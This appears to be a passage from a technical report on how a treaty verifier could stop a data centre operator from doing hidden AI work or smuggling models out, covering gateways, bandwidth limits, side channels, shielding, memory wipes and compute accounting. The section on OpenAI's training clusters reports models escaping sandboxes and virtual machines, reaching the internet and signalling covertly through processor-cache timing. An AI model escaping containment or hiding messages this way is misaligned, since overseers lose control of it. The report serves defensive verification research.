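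Such proofs can rule out many software errors that an attacker might exploit to move from one part of the building to another. They help less with the answers that an inference data centre has to send out to be useful, because an answer can follow the protocol and still hide a message in its wording. A data diode on the way out would let that message through, so limits on the amount of output and some check of its content would still be necessary.

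RAND believes that engineers could build these centres now with proven technology, and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes. It acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would make them unsuitable for most purposes, and suggests using them first for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A slow link and delayed answers would be less of a problem for a military planning service with a few hundred users than for a chatbot with hundreds of millions.

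RAND's design protects a trusted operator from outsiders. Under a treaty, the operator might also cheat, so a Verifier would need its own evidence that the partitions and diodes were in place.

### OpenAI cuts off its training clusters

It is hard to close every route out of a data centre, even for an operator that wants to. In July 2026, for example, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and later restored a more limited way to run code.

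Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI kept some outside connections for measurements, logging and authentication. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that in September a model in training nevertheless reached the internet through a misconfigured DNS resolver, the service that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October.

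Since then, OpenAI has trained its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three layers of isolation. Sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. For browsing tasks, the models use a large stored collection of web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that agents can communicate only with other agents they are permitted to contact.

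OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. To communicate, they altered data in a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, and timed how long it took to load. They also found weaknesses in almost every service that OpenAI had kept for measurements, logging and authentication. The company says it has fixed the flaws and added monitoring for models' attempts to collaborate.

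Those services send out the kind of routine traffic that Cankaya considers the biggest unknown at the boundary. At OpenAI, they caused a problem by giving models a way onto the internet, not by carrying too much data. A gateway that only recorded the traffic would have preserved evidence of the break-ins without preventing them. But a finished model eventually has to leave the cluster, and a rival would want to know which model it was. A gateway would help with that, which isolation does not address.

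OpenAI has said publicly that live internet access is unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. Some tests of AI agents will still need it, and holding outputs until they are checked may suit these tests well. A test involves far less traffic than a public chatbot, so evaluators could allow requests only to certain destinations and hold each one until a separate system approves it.

Complete physical separation would be more expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said it would require research teams to work at data centres around the world, and questioned whether the extra security would justify this.

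### Slowing the links between machines

Limits on the traffic between machines can block a forbidden training run before there is a finished model to smuggle out. Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed limits high enough to let a model's answers through but too low for the gradients that machines exchange during training. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested the idea on real chips.

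The experiment measured traffic between two machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, connected by a 100-gigabit link. The training tests used a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. The inference tests, which ran trained models to produce outputs, used a text model with 70 billion parameters, an image generator and a video generator.

| Work | Traffic between the two machines |
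|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| Training with rare exchanges | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Answering text questions | About 10 kilobytes per second |

Video generation used less of the link's capacity than image generation, because each video took so long to compute. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 megabyte per second for this small system. All the inference tests stayed below that limit once the model had loaded. Ordinary training would have been limited to about 1/2,000 of the capacity it used.

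The training with rare exchanges used DiLoCo to try to evade the limit. In DiLoCo, each machine trains separately for many steps, in this case 500, before the machines combine their results. This reduced the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts were still easy to detect.

The method might still be usable under a hard limit, even though the bursts can be detected. At 1 megabyte per second, sending 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours, whereas the ordinary run moved 10 terabytes in about 83 minutes at roughly 2 gigabytes per second. The limit might therefore slow this training by a factor of about 20, if both runs did the same amount of work. Exchanging results less often, or compressing them, would reduce the delay.

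Larger models are harder to train under such a limit because they require exchanging more data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that one set of gradients for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, is about 1.3 terabytes. They estimate that a group of 72 chips running this model to answer questions needs only about 1.4 megabytes per second. At that speed, a single exchange would take 11 days, whereas 500 training steps of ten seconds each would take 83 minutes. A secret training run would spend almost all its time waiting unless it used much better compression.

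The estimate for answering questions counts two bytes per token. Streamed answers with 200 bytes of labels around each token would need 100 times as much, so either the limit would have to be much looser or the Prover would have to add the labels after the data passes the limit. Adding them afterwards is probably better because it also leaves less capacity for smuggling. Even if each link is slow, a large site's combined output could still be fast. A site with 100,000 chips would have almost 1,400 groups of 72, and at 1.4 megabytes per second each, they could together send out a terabyte in less than nine minutes.

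Loading a model is also a problem, because a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days to load at 1 megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest making exceptions for rare bursts, or having a trusted server check the weights before sending them on. A fast link that carries data only into the group could solve much of this problem while still forcing the machines to send their gradients out through the slow link.

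Their prototype would not convince a rival, because it runs the Verifier's software on the Prover's machines, where the Prover could falsify the readings. It also takes a reading only every 15 seconds, so it could miss short bursts. A separate alarm for more than two gigabytes in an hour would still catch large totals, and a hard limit would not depend on the readings. Amodo has built a prototype that enforces limits with separate network processors.

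Even a secure limit would leave some kinds of training possible. A small model can train within one group of chips. Methods that change only a small part of a model produce much less data to exchange. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is mostly the same work as answering questions. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test these methods, and a Prover could use them to make an existing model considerably more capable.

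## Physical channels that go around the gateway

A gateway is useful only if data cannot leave by another route. Cankaya and colleagues assume that the SeGaDev is the data centre's only connection to the outside world and leave it to others to ensure this. The assumption is hard to satisfy because the Prover owns the building, chooses the equipment and can take years to prepare.

A side channel is an unintended physical route for data. Most research on side channels concerns spies who steal secrets from an unwilling owner. In MIRI's May 2026 survey, Cankaya considered the opposite case, in which the owner wants its machines to leak data and the Verifier has to prevent it.

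### Walls, wires and water

The figures below come from the survey, except for the memory card, which is simple arithmetic.

| Route | Possible rate | Basis | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips | 300 kilobits per second close up, 100 through 15 centimetres of concrete | Experiment | Metal enclosure and jamming |
| Power cables | Several megabits per second with special equipment, 1 kilobit with software alone | Existing products and an experiment | Filters and added noise |
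| Sound in air | 800 kilobits per second at 0.7 metres, 180 at 6 metres | Experiments | Metal sheets and bends in air ducts |
| Vibration in metal | 17 megabits per second through 6 centimetres of steel | Experiment | Air gaps and soft mountings |
| Sound in cooling water | 4 megabits per second across layers of steel and water | Experiment | A break in the water column |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kilobits per second | Cankaya's calculation | Grounding |
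| Hidden optical fibre | Megabits per second or far more | Cankaya's estimate | Inspection |
| A person carrying out a one-terabyte memory card every day | 93 megabits per second on average | Arithmetic | Searches at the exit |

The experiments used short distances and favourable conditions, such as clean, flat metal surfaces, so much less data would probably get through in a working data centre. But a state could spend far more than the academics who ran the experiments, and Cankaya suspects that most work in this field is secret.

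The radio result is especially a problem for inspectors because it needed no added transmitter, so someone who took the server apart would find only standard parts. If time were short, Cankaya would deal with radio and power cables first.

People could also carry data out of the building. Scher and Thiergart propose that both parties monitor the entrances, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do under the START nuclear treaty. They expect existing fences and cameras to be enough, but they aim to stop people removing AI chips, which are much easier to spot than memory cards. Baker and colleagues suggest checking staff for storage devices as they leave rooms that handle sensitive data. In the Cankaya system overview, monitors also record which equipment each visitor touches.

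### How noise limits a hidden signal

The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which any signal can carry data through noise:

*C* = *B* × log2(1 + SNR).

*C* is the capacity in bits per second. *B* is the bandwidth, the width of the range of frequencies the signal uses, in hertz. It determines how many separate pulses the sender can transmit each second. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. It determines how many strengths of pulse the receiver can tell apart. If signal and noise are equally strong, SNR is 1 and each hertz of bandwidth carries one bit per second.

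Engineers measure such ratios in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. Suppose a Verifier wants to hold a radio band 1 gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit per second. Then

log2(1 + SNR) = 1,000 / 10^9 = 10^−6,

SNR = 2^(10^−6) − 1 ≈ 6.9 × 10^−7 ≈ −62 dB.

The signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Even at 22 dB below the noise, or about 160 times weaker, the same band could still carry 10 megabits per second, because a receiver can combine many faint pulses over time.

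The theorem holds however cleverly the Prover encodes its message, so Cankaya prefers to rely on physics rather than guess what a rival's engineers can do. The theorem also explains why some routes, such as slow magnetic signals, matter less. These signals pass through a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, but their bandwidth is tiny. One experiment achieved 40 bits per second at 1.5 metres. The survey's design leaves such slow routes open.

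### A leak small enough to accept

Blocking every bit would be extremely expensive and probably impossible. Cankaya therefore aims for a limit of a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take

(70 × 10^9 × 8) / 5,000 = 1.12 × 10^8 seconds,

or about three and a half years. Secret training across several groups of chips would be equally hopeless. The low-communication training run that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested exchanged about 100 gigabytes, which would take five years at this speed.

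The argument works for large files, but 5 kilobits per second still adds up to 54 megabytes a day, roughly the text of fifty books. That is enough to stream four or five chatbot answers at full speed, so a Prover could secretly use a model to write propaganda or plan cyber attacks. A 256-bit encryption key would take a twentieth of a second to send, and an update to 0.1 per cent of the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 31 hours.

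Leaks can also add up across a site, because Cankaya's limit applies to each rack or pod. The example design encloses racks in groups of eight, with 72 chips per rack, so a site with 100,000 chips would have about 174 groups. If each group leaked 5 kilobits per second, the site would leak 870 kilobits per second. The same model could then leave in about a week, with each group sending a different part. The Prover would have to hide senders in many places, which increases the risk of discovery. But the three-year figure describes only one group, so a treaty would need a limit for the whole site.

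### Making the signal weaker

In the example design, each group of racks stands inside a sheet-metal enclosure. A millimetre of steel absorbs nearly all radiation at the frequencies that memory chips emit, so leaks come from doors and openings. Cables, air and water therefore pass through channels with at least two right-angle bends. Metal also reflects about 99.99 per cent of the energy of airborne ultrasound. Cankaya would let the cooling water fall through air into a plastic tank to break the path for sound in the water. A sheet of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if someone drilled up from a tunnel.

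Power cables are harder to protect. A filter can remove high frequencies, but it has to pass the mains current, and commercial filters usually pass some higher frequencies as well. If 10 kilohertz of bandwidth remains and the hidden signal is as strong as the noise, each cable can carry 10 kilobits per second. A group of racks with 64 cables could then leak 640 kilobits per second, or 4.3 megabits per second if the signal were 100 times stronger than the noise. Cankaya would inject noise into each cable and expects this to leave only tens of bits per second. Across 64 cables, that would still be between one and six kilobits per second, which could use up the group's whole allowance.

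Signals hidden in the light on monitored fibres disappear if equipment at the enclosure's boundary converts all the light to electricity and back, as the gateway does.

### Jamming while listening

A jammer fills the enclosure with radio noise that the Prover cannot predict. This noise would normally also stop the Verifier's own sensors from detecting signals. Military engineers get around this with "look-through" jamming, in which the jammer pauses briefly so that the sensors can take readings. Alternatively, the jammer runs continuously and the sensors subtract the known noise pattern. Researchers have used this second method to reduce the noise in ordinary radios by 39 dB. The pattern has to stay secret, because a Prover who learned it could subtract the noise too.

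These measures reinforce one another. Jamming forces a sender to transmit more strongly, which makes the signal easier for the sensors to detect. A more powerful transmitter or a more sensitive receiver is also harder to hide from inspectors. The enclosure stops the jammer from disrupting radios elsewhere, which may make it easier to comply with laws against jamming.

Cankaya combines the effects in one formula:

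SNR ≤ (*P* × *a*) / *J*,

where *P* is the strongest signal that inspectors and sensors would miss, *a* is the fraction of it that gets through the barriers, and *J* is the power of the jamming.

This seems right for a signal from one enclosed group of racks to another, since the receiving group has its own jammer. It looks too optimistic for a receiver outside the enclosures, where the walls weaken the jamming as much as the signal, so the ratio between them stays the same. Thicker walls help only once the jamming that leaks out is fainter than the natural noise outside.

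If the sensors miss any signal more than 39 dB below the jamming, a signal just under that threshold could carry about 180 kilobits per second to such a receiver in a 1-gigahertz band. The sensors could detect weaker signals by measuring for longer. A second noise source outside the walls would also help, but it would bring back the interference that the enclosure was supposed to contain.

### Searching the hardware

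Inspectors can check most enclosures quickly by running a transmitter inside and measuring how much of the signal leaks out. Opening a server takes it out of service for a while but can reveal an undeclared disk or antenna. X-rays can show whether a part differs from a known good example. Inspectors could also take a few racks to a laboratory and dismantle them completely.

By the usual sampling formula, a small number of teardowns can prove little. A site with 100,000 chips has about 1,400 racks. If the Prover had altered a tenth of the racks, taking apart ten at random would have a 65 per cent chance of including an altered one. If it had altered only one, the chance would be 0.7 per cent, yet one rack might be enough to send out a few kilobits per second. Cankaya is unsure whether teardowns favour the inspector or the cheat, but expects that intelligence services would know where to look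 and that a Prover could never be certain what they would miss.

### What the defences would cost

Cankaya estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks. At $4 million per rack, this is about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the value of the equipment inside. The cost of the power filters is the most uncertain because the estimate assumes mass production, but manufacturers mostly build them by hand to order.

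For a site with 100,000 chips, the total would be roughly $6 million to $26 million. This estimate excludes guards and inspections, and dismantling ten racks once could destroy $40 million of hardware. It also cannot include converting all the light that leaves a group of training racks, which Cankaya puts at up to several per cent of the servers' cost. The parts for a site that serves customers could therefore plausibly total less than 1 per cent, but the full cost of protecting a site could be much higher.

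### Rooms built for secrets

Governments have long built rooms that block radio signals. The US National Security Agency's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994) requires filters that weaken signals on power lines by at least 100 dB between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. Testers have to measure around the whole door frame, the air ducts and every joint they can reach, and the worst measurement counts as the room's result. The room must then perform just as well for five years without major maintenance.

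Companies sell rooms that block most radio frequencies this well. ETS-Lindgren's *Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026) lists 100 to 110 dB of attenuation for radio waves from 30 megahertz to 40 gigahertz, but only 20 dB for magnetic fields at 1 kilohertz.

Cankaya mentions enclosures that achieve 100 dB when discussing the 62 dB target, but the 100 dB figure compares the signal inside with the signal outside, while the 62 dB target compares the signal with the noise. If a signal inside the enclosure is 50 dB stronger than the noise outside, losing 100 dB leaves it only 50 dB below that noise. A 1 gigahertz band could then carry about 14 kilobits per second.

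Performance also depends heavily on workmanship. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* (In Compliance Magazine) compares a room built to the NSA standard with one based on the usual American construction rules for rooms that hold classified information. The second room had radio-proof doors and filters, but its shielding was weaker by 55 dB or more on average, and by up to 80 dB. Its owner had asked for only 10 to 30 dB of shielding, and it had windows, so the gap is not a fair measure of what builders can achieve. But the article describes ordinary mistakes that ruin good materials, such as screws driven through the shielding and hundreds of rods that hold up pipes.

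An AI data centre is much harder to shield than an office because its enclosures need large openings for power, cooling and fibre, and technicians have to open the doors for repairs. Cankaya therefore doesn't expect cheap enclosures to meet the NSA standard, and relies on jamming and sensors to compensate.

### The SL5 standard

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest level on a scale that RAND introduced in 2024 for protecting AI models. It is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, including operations with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the detailed requirements, developed with security staff from AI companies and former government officials.

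The draft would put every machine connected to a protected model inside a hardened zone with continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no wireless devices and, as far as safety rules allow, no windows. The racks that process the most sensitive models would need shielding to the NSA standard. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Staff would have to inspect critical hardware before using it and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays.

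Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies cannot add these protections at short notice, but Cankaya thinks a treaty's defences could go into existing data centres quickly. They differ partly because SL5 has to stop thieves who may not fear discovery, while a treaty's Verifier can accept a small leak. Thiergart and colleagues also have not settled how much shielding the racks need, and list a weaker version of the NSA standard as an option.

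Even so, SL5 also allows slow leaks. Its draft requires hardware that caps outgoing data, and calls for other protections where models are not much larger than the outputs that need to leave.

SL5, like RAND's secure data centre, would not satisfy a rival by itself. The draft has a company's own security officer certify the building, and questions how much assurance that gives compared with government approval.

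### Does the defender have the advantage?

Cankaya argues that it does, because a covert adversary has to evade every layer on every attempt. The argument is persuasive for large, sustained transfers, which need strong signals or a lot of time. It is much less certain at a few kilobits per second, where one altered rack or badly fitted door might be enough and the Prover could have rehearsed on a replica.

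Cankaya suggests telling the Prover that the sensors can detect at least a certain signal, without revealing how much more sensitive they are. But a sensitive antenna beside AI chips is also well suited to stealing secrets from them, so the system overview has both parties check that the sensors work as specified and allows the sensors to send out only an alarm. A Prover that can examine the sensors this closely will probably learn how sensitive they are.

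The evidence is also thin. The survey took three weeks and draws on published experiments and calculations rather than tests of the complete design. Cankaya asked readers to look for missing routes, but outside experts have published little criticism. The later system overview lists look-through jamming, enclosures that can be mass-produced and cheap power filters as open research problems. It also calls for attack teams to try to run undeclared work on monitored hardware and get the results out.

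Some of these tests would be easy to start. Cankaya says electrical engineers could demonstrate look-through jamming as a simple project, with little more than household electronics.

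## Hidden work that sends out little

Even a perfect gateway in a building that leaked nothing would only stop the results of secret work from leaving. The work itself could still go on inside, and some results fit into a few bits.

Suppose a treaty bans research into new training methods, and a Prover secretly trains small models in 1,000 different ways, compares them and deletes them all. The Prover only needs to learn which method worked best, and identifying one of 1,000 methods takes about 10 bits (log2(1,000) ≈ 10). It could then use that method at a site the Verifier doesn't know about, or save it until the treaty ends.

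### How small a result can be

The table shows how long different results would take to send out through two slow channels. A Prover could send roughly one kilobit a day by faking hardware failures. Affordable defences against physical leaks might still let through one kilobit a second.

| Result | Size | At 1 kilobit a day | At 1 kilobit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes or no | 1 bit | 1.4 minutes | 1 millisecond |
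| The best of 1,000 designs | 10 bits | 14 minutes | 10 milliseconds |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 6 hours | 0.26 seconds |
| A 1,000-token answer | 17,000 bits | 17 days | 17 seconds |
| A 100-kilobyte program | 800,000 bits | 2.2 years | 13 minutes |
| A one-terabyte model | 8 × 10^12 bits | 22 million years | 250 years |

Cankaya and colleagues think the main remaining risk is secret work that sends out only a tiny signal. They say the Verifier needs separate checks on how the chips are used.

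### Instructions hidden in prompts

Secret work also needs instructions, and incoming data is harder to control than outgoing data. Auditors can check an answer by rerunning the declared model, but they cannot calculate what a customer should have asked. Prompts are free text, so the Prover's own staff can pose as customers and hide instructions in them. If the Prover has already hidden a program in the data centre, a few bits of input may be enough to start it.

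Prompts could also carry much larger hidden data, such as a whole model. Using DeepSeek's figures, Cankaya estimates that a pod of 256 accelerators receives about 1.8 megabytes of prompts a second. At that rate, a site with 100,000 accelerators would receive about 700 megabytes a second. If 1 per cent of this were hidden data, an undeclared one-terabyte model could enter in less than two days. Baker and colleagues warn against assuming that the data entering a cluster during training is the training data, because a Prover could encode other data or models in harmless-looking inputs. The Prover could also generate training data inside the cluster.

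Cankaya and colleagues suggest that a gateway could rewrite prompts and media files while preserving their meaning, which would destroy a message hidden in the exact choice of words. They warn that rewriting might also make the service worse, and they leave the idea to future research.

The harm to the service could be serious. A customer who wants a paragraph proofread needs the model to see the original mistakes, and a programmer needs the code to arrive unchanged. Recompressing a photograph could make small print unreadable. The gateway would also have to run a language model on every prompt, and both parties would have to trust that model not to alter customers' requests.

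Rewriting prompts would not remove a signal carried by their meaning. An accomplice who asked about one of 1,024 agreed topics would send 10 bits with each prompt. Rewriting might therefore keep out a large model, but it probably wouldn't block the signal to start a job. The Verifier would have to detect the job while it was running or find traces of it afterwards.

### Taps between the machines

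East-west taps cover two kinds of link inside the data centre. Cankaya would treat the two kinds differently because one carries far more data than the other.

| Links | What taps can reveal | What the taps record | Estimated share of the data centre's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between accelerators and file storage | Which models and datasets the machines load, and when they save a partly trained model | Hashes of everything | 0.3 to 0.5% |
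| Between accelerators, where the links are optical | Gradients and other intermediate results | Random samples | 0.2 to 1.5% |

Storage traffic comes in bursts. DeepSeek's storage system averages about 3 gigabytes a second but peaks at about 40. Several pods could therefore share one set of hashing chips, as long as they did not all peak at once. The Prover would keep the underlying data at least until auditors had screened it.

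The links between accelerators carry too much data to record in full. At full capacity, the training links of one 256-accelerator pod would carry about 2,200 petabytes a day. That is more data than all the answers the example site, with its 100,000 accelerators, would send out in a year.

Cankaya would take random samples by copying the signals from all 256 optical fibres leaving the pod to an optical switch, which would pass one signal at a time to a recorder. The parts would cost about $25,000 for a pod worth $12 million. Tapping links deeper inside the pod would cost more, since many of them would need new optical equipment.

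A small sample can identify a large calculation. As a language model reads a text, it stores intermediate results in a cache, and one slice of that cache can identify a calculation on tens of thousands of tokens. The Prover would label each transfer with its job, layer and training step, so that auditors knew which part of the declared work to replay. But a replay that differed by a tiny rounding error would produce a different hash. Cankaya therefore suggests that the taps might store the samples themselves rather than their hashes. The Verifier's equipment would then hold some of the Prover's secrets, so it would need much stricter protection than a device that sends out only hashes.

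These taps would make it much harder to train a large model across many pods or load an undeclared model. They would be less effective against work that uses a declared model already in memory. Searching for an encryption key could escape them almost entirely, because each chip can try different keys without communicating with the others.

Copper links, which passive splitters cannot tap, are another weakness. Nvidia already connects 72 accelerators with copper inside one rack, and Cankaya thinks a single rack of Nvidia's planned NVL576 system could train a model that would have counted as leading in early 2026. To tap copper links, the Verifier would need the makers of the switches or signal-boosting chips to add a monitoring port. Cankaya expects it would be at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

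The costs are estimates based on parts prices, and Cankaya does not report a prototype of the random sampler. Supply may be a bigger obstacle than price. The world's stock of AI chips in early 2026 was equivalent to about 58,600 such pods, and each pod would need an optical switch. Manufacturers made only about 10,000 of these switches in 2023. Cankaya would therefore start with gateways, add storage taps within about a year, and tap the links between accelerators over several years.

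### Wiping the memory

A Prover that secretly trains a model over several weeks has to store the unfinished model somewhere. If the Verifier can make the Prover wipe the machines, the Prover must either lose the model or smuggle it out past the gateway and back in. Cankaya's system overview includes wipes as an extra defence alongside network taps.

In the simplest version, the Verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. Random data cannot be compressed, so a machine that secretly kept something else would not have room for all the random data and would answer some requests incorrectly. Researchers have developed such methods to clear malware from cheap internet-connected devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reported the first tests of this kind of software on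 real devices.

AI hardware has so much memory that, by samdorey's estimate in *Memory Wipes*, sending enough random data to fill a rack would take two to three hours. The post describes experiments by Amodo Design, which instead has the machine generate the data from a short seed, using a series of hashes in which each value depends on earlier ones.

The machine could cheat by deleting some values and recalculating them when asked, so the Verifier sets a deadline. In Amodo's tests, the main processor could calculate 40.9 million hashes a second. In one millisecond it could therefore calculate

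40.9 × 10^6 × 0.001 = 40,900 hashes.

Amodo arranged the data so that replacing a missing value would take at least 65,536 hashes, which is too many to finish in time.

The first test wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, and also wiped an attached drive. Amodo then tested a server with Nvidia H200 chips. Scaling up the results, it estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Amodo corrected its original calculations, which had left out part of the security requirement.

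Disks are much slower. Amodo's one-terabyte drive had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second, but slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. Filling the 15 terabytes of disk space in a GB200 tray could take more than 24 hours. A weekly wipe of working memory would take about 0.4 per cent of the machine's time, and including the disks would raise that to 14 per cent. Amodo is considering designs that keep the disks separate from the computing trays.

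A Prover could also move its secret data to another machine during the wipe. Amodo's one-millisecond deadline would not prevent this, because fetching data from a nearby server takes only one or two microseconds. The Verifier would have to either disconnect the machines or wipe them all at once, along with the network switches, which also have memory. A machine can read its own memory in about a tenth of a microsecond, so a precise enough timer might detect that it is using another machine's memory. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

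The software that performs the wipe has to occupy some memory, which Amodo hopes to reduce to less than a gigabyte. If a gigabyte survived on each of 1,000 machines, they could together preserve a one-terabyte model. A search for an encryption key would need far less space, since it only has to record which keys have been tried. Wipes are therefore much better at interrupting secret training than at stopping this kind of search.

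### Keeping the memory full

A stricter approach would keep a chip's memory full and query the chip continuously, leaving no space or time for other work. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* sketches how this could show that a chip is idle. The Verifier repeatedly requests a calculation that depends on all the stored data, and the chip has to return the result quickly.

The Prover might move some of the data to disk or give the calculation to another processor. Reading the data back from disk should be too slow on an Nvidia H100, whose memory delivers data roughly 300 times as fast as the disk connection. The author is less sure about the other processor and has not tested the scheme on an H100.

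Extending the scheme to a chip that is doing useful work would be much harder. The proposed method would slow the chip enormously because it requires program obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that someone can run it without learning how it works. The author also doubts that the scheme is needed, and suggests putting the chips in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician could set up each one together. That would avoid the cryptography, but each government would have to let a rival help run its computers.

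### Accounting for computing capacity

A Verifier could also compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. If a site's chips could do 100 units of work and the Prover could show evidence for 99, only one unit would be left for secret work. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. It is meant to show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a violation.

At a large site, even a small gap leaves room for a lot of work. Suppose 100,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second. Over a year, they could perform about 3.2 × 10^27 operations. The strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty is 10^24, which is

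10^24 / (3.2 × 10^27) ≈ 0.03 per cent

of that total. It would be very difficult to account for all but 0.03 per cent of a site's capacity, given repairs, idle periods and changes in demand. A training run of 10^26 operations would use about 3 per cent, which accounting has a better chance of revealing.

The Prover could also create a gap by claiming that its software is inefficient. Auditors could test this claim by running the declared work on the same type of hardware and timing it. For large training runs, limits on the links between machines avoid this problem because they don't depend on the Prover's claims about efficiency.

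Baker and colleagues suggest that the cluster's system software could add GPU-hours to its signed record of each job. The Verifier would then have to trust software running on the Prover's machines. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores whether an outsider could instead estimate a GPU's use from measurements of computing effort and memory behaviour, without trusting the hardware's own readings.

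Rounding errors can also expose a false claim about batch size, the number of prompts that a chip processes together. But Cankaya found that some batch sizes produce identical results. In one example, adding a fifth prompt to a batch of four did not change the first prompt's results. When models read texts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting the results. A Prover could hide extra work wherever batch size does not affect the results, so auditors would also need to check how long each batch took.

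### How much harm fits through a small leak

Defenders have not yet agreed on a threat model, a description of the attacks their system has to stop. Cankaya's system overview leaves open how much secret work would matter, and whether a Prover would need several secret training runs to defeat a treaty meant to slow AI development. It also leaves open how much harm a Prover could do by secretly running existing models or improving them through reinforcement learning.

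Cankaya's study of network taps considers a Prover that wants to smuggle out 0.1 per cent of the text from a site producing 100 million tokens a second, a threshold the study calls somewhat arbitrary. This would take between 1.6 and 3.2 megabits per second. Cankaya guesses that routine messages could still hide 100 bits per second under strict rules, so the Prover would need at least 16,000 times that rate.

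Even 100 bits per second could carry between 270,000 and 540,000 tokens a day, enough for several novels. The Prover could also keep a model's long reasoning inside the building and send out only the conclusions. The share of text that escapes is therefore a poor measure of harm.

MIRI's survey of physical leaks bases its limit mainly on how long a large model would take to escape, so it gives little guidance about keys or research findings. The *Notes* attempt a more general definition, in which a secure system would have a 99 per cent chance of catching the Prover if the Prover performed any calculation outside a permitted class. They consider this too restrictive because it could forbid harmless by-products of the declared work, and they ask researchers to list the specific properties that a treaty would need to verify.

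Experiments could provide some of the missing evidence. For example, a research team could spend a week testing training methods on a cluster and take away only 1,000 bits of results. A second team could then try to train a better model using those bits, while a third tried to do the same without them. Repeating this with different limits would show how much a small leak helps with at least one kind of forbidden research.
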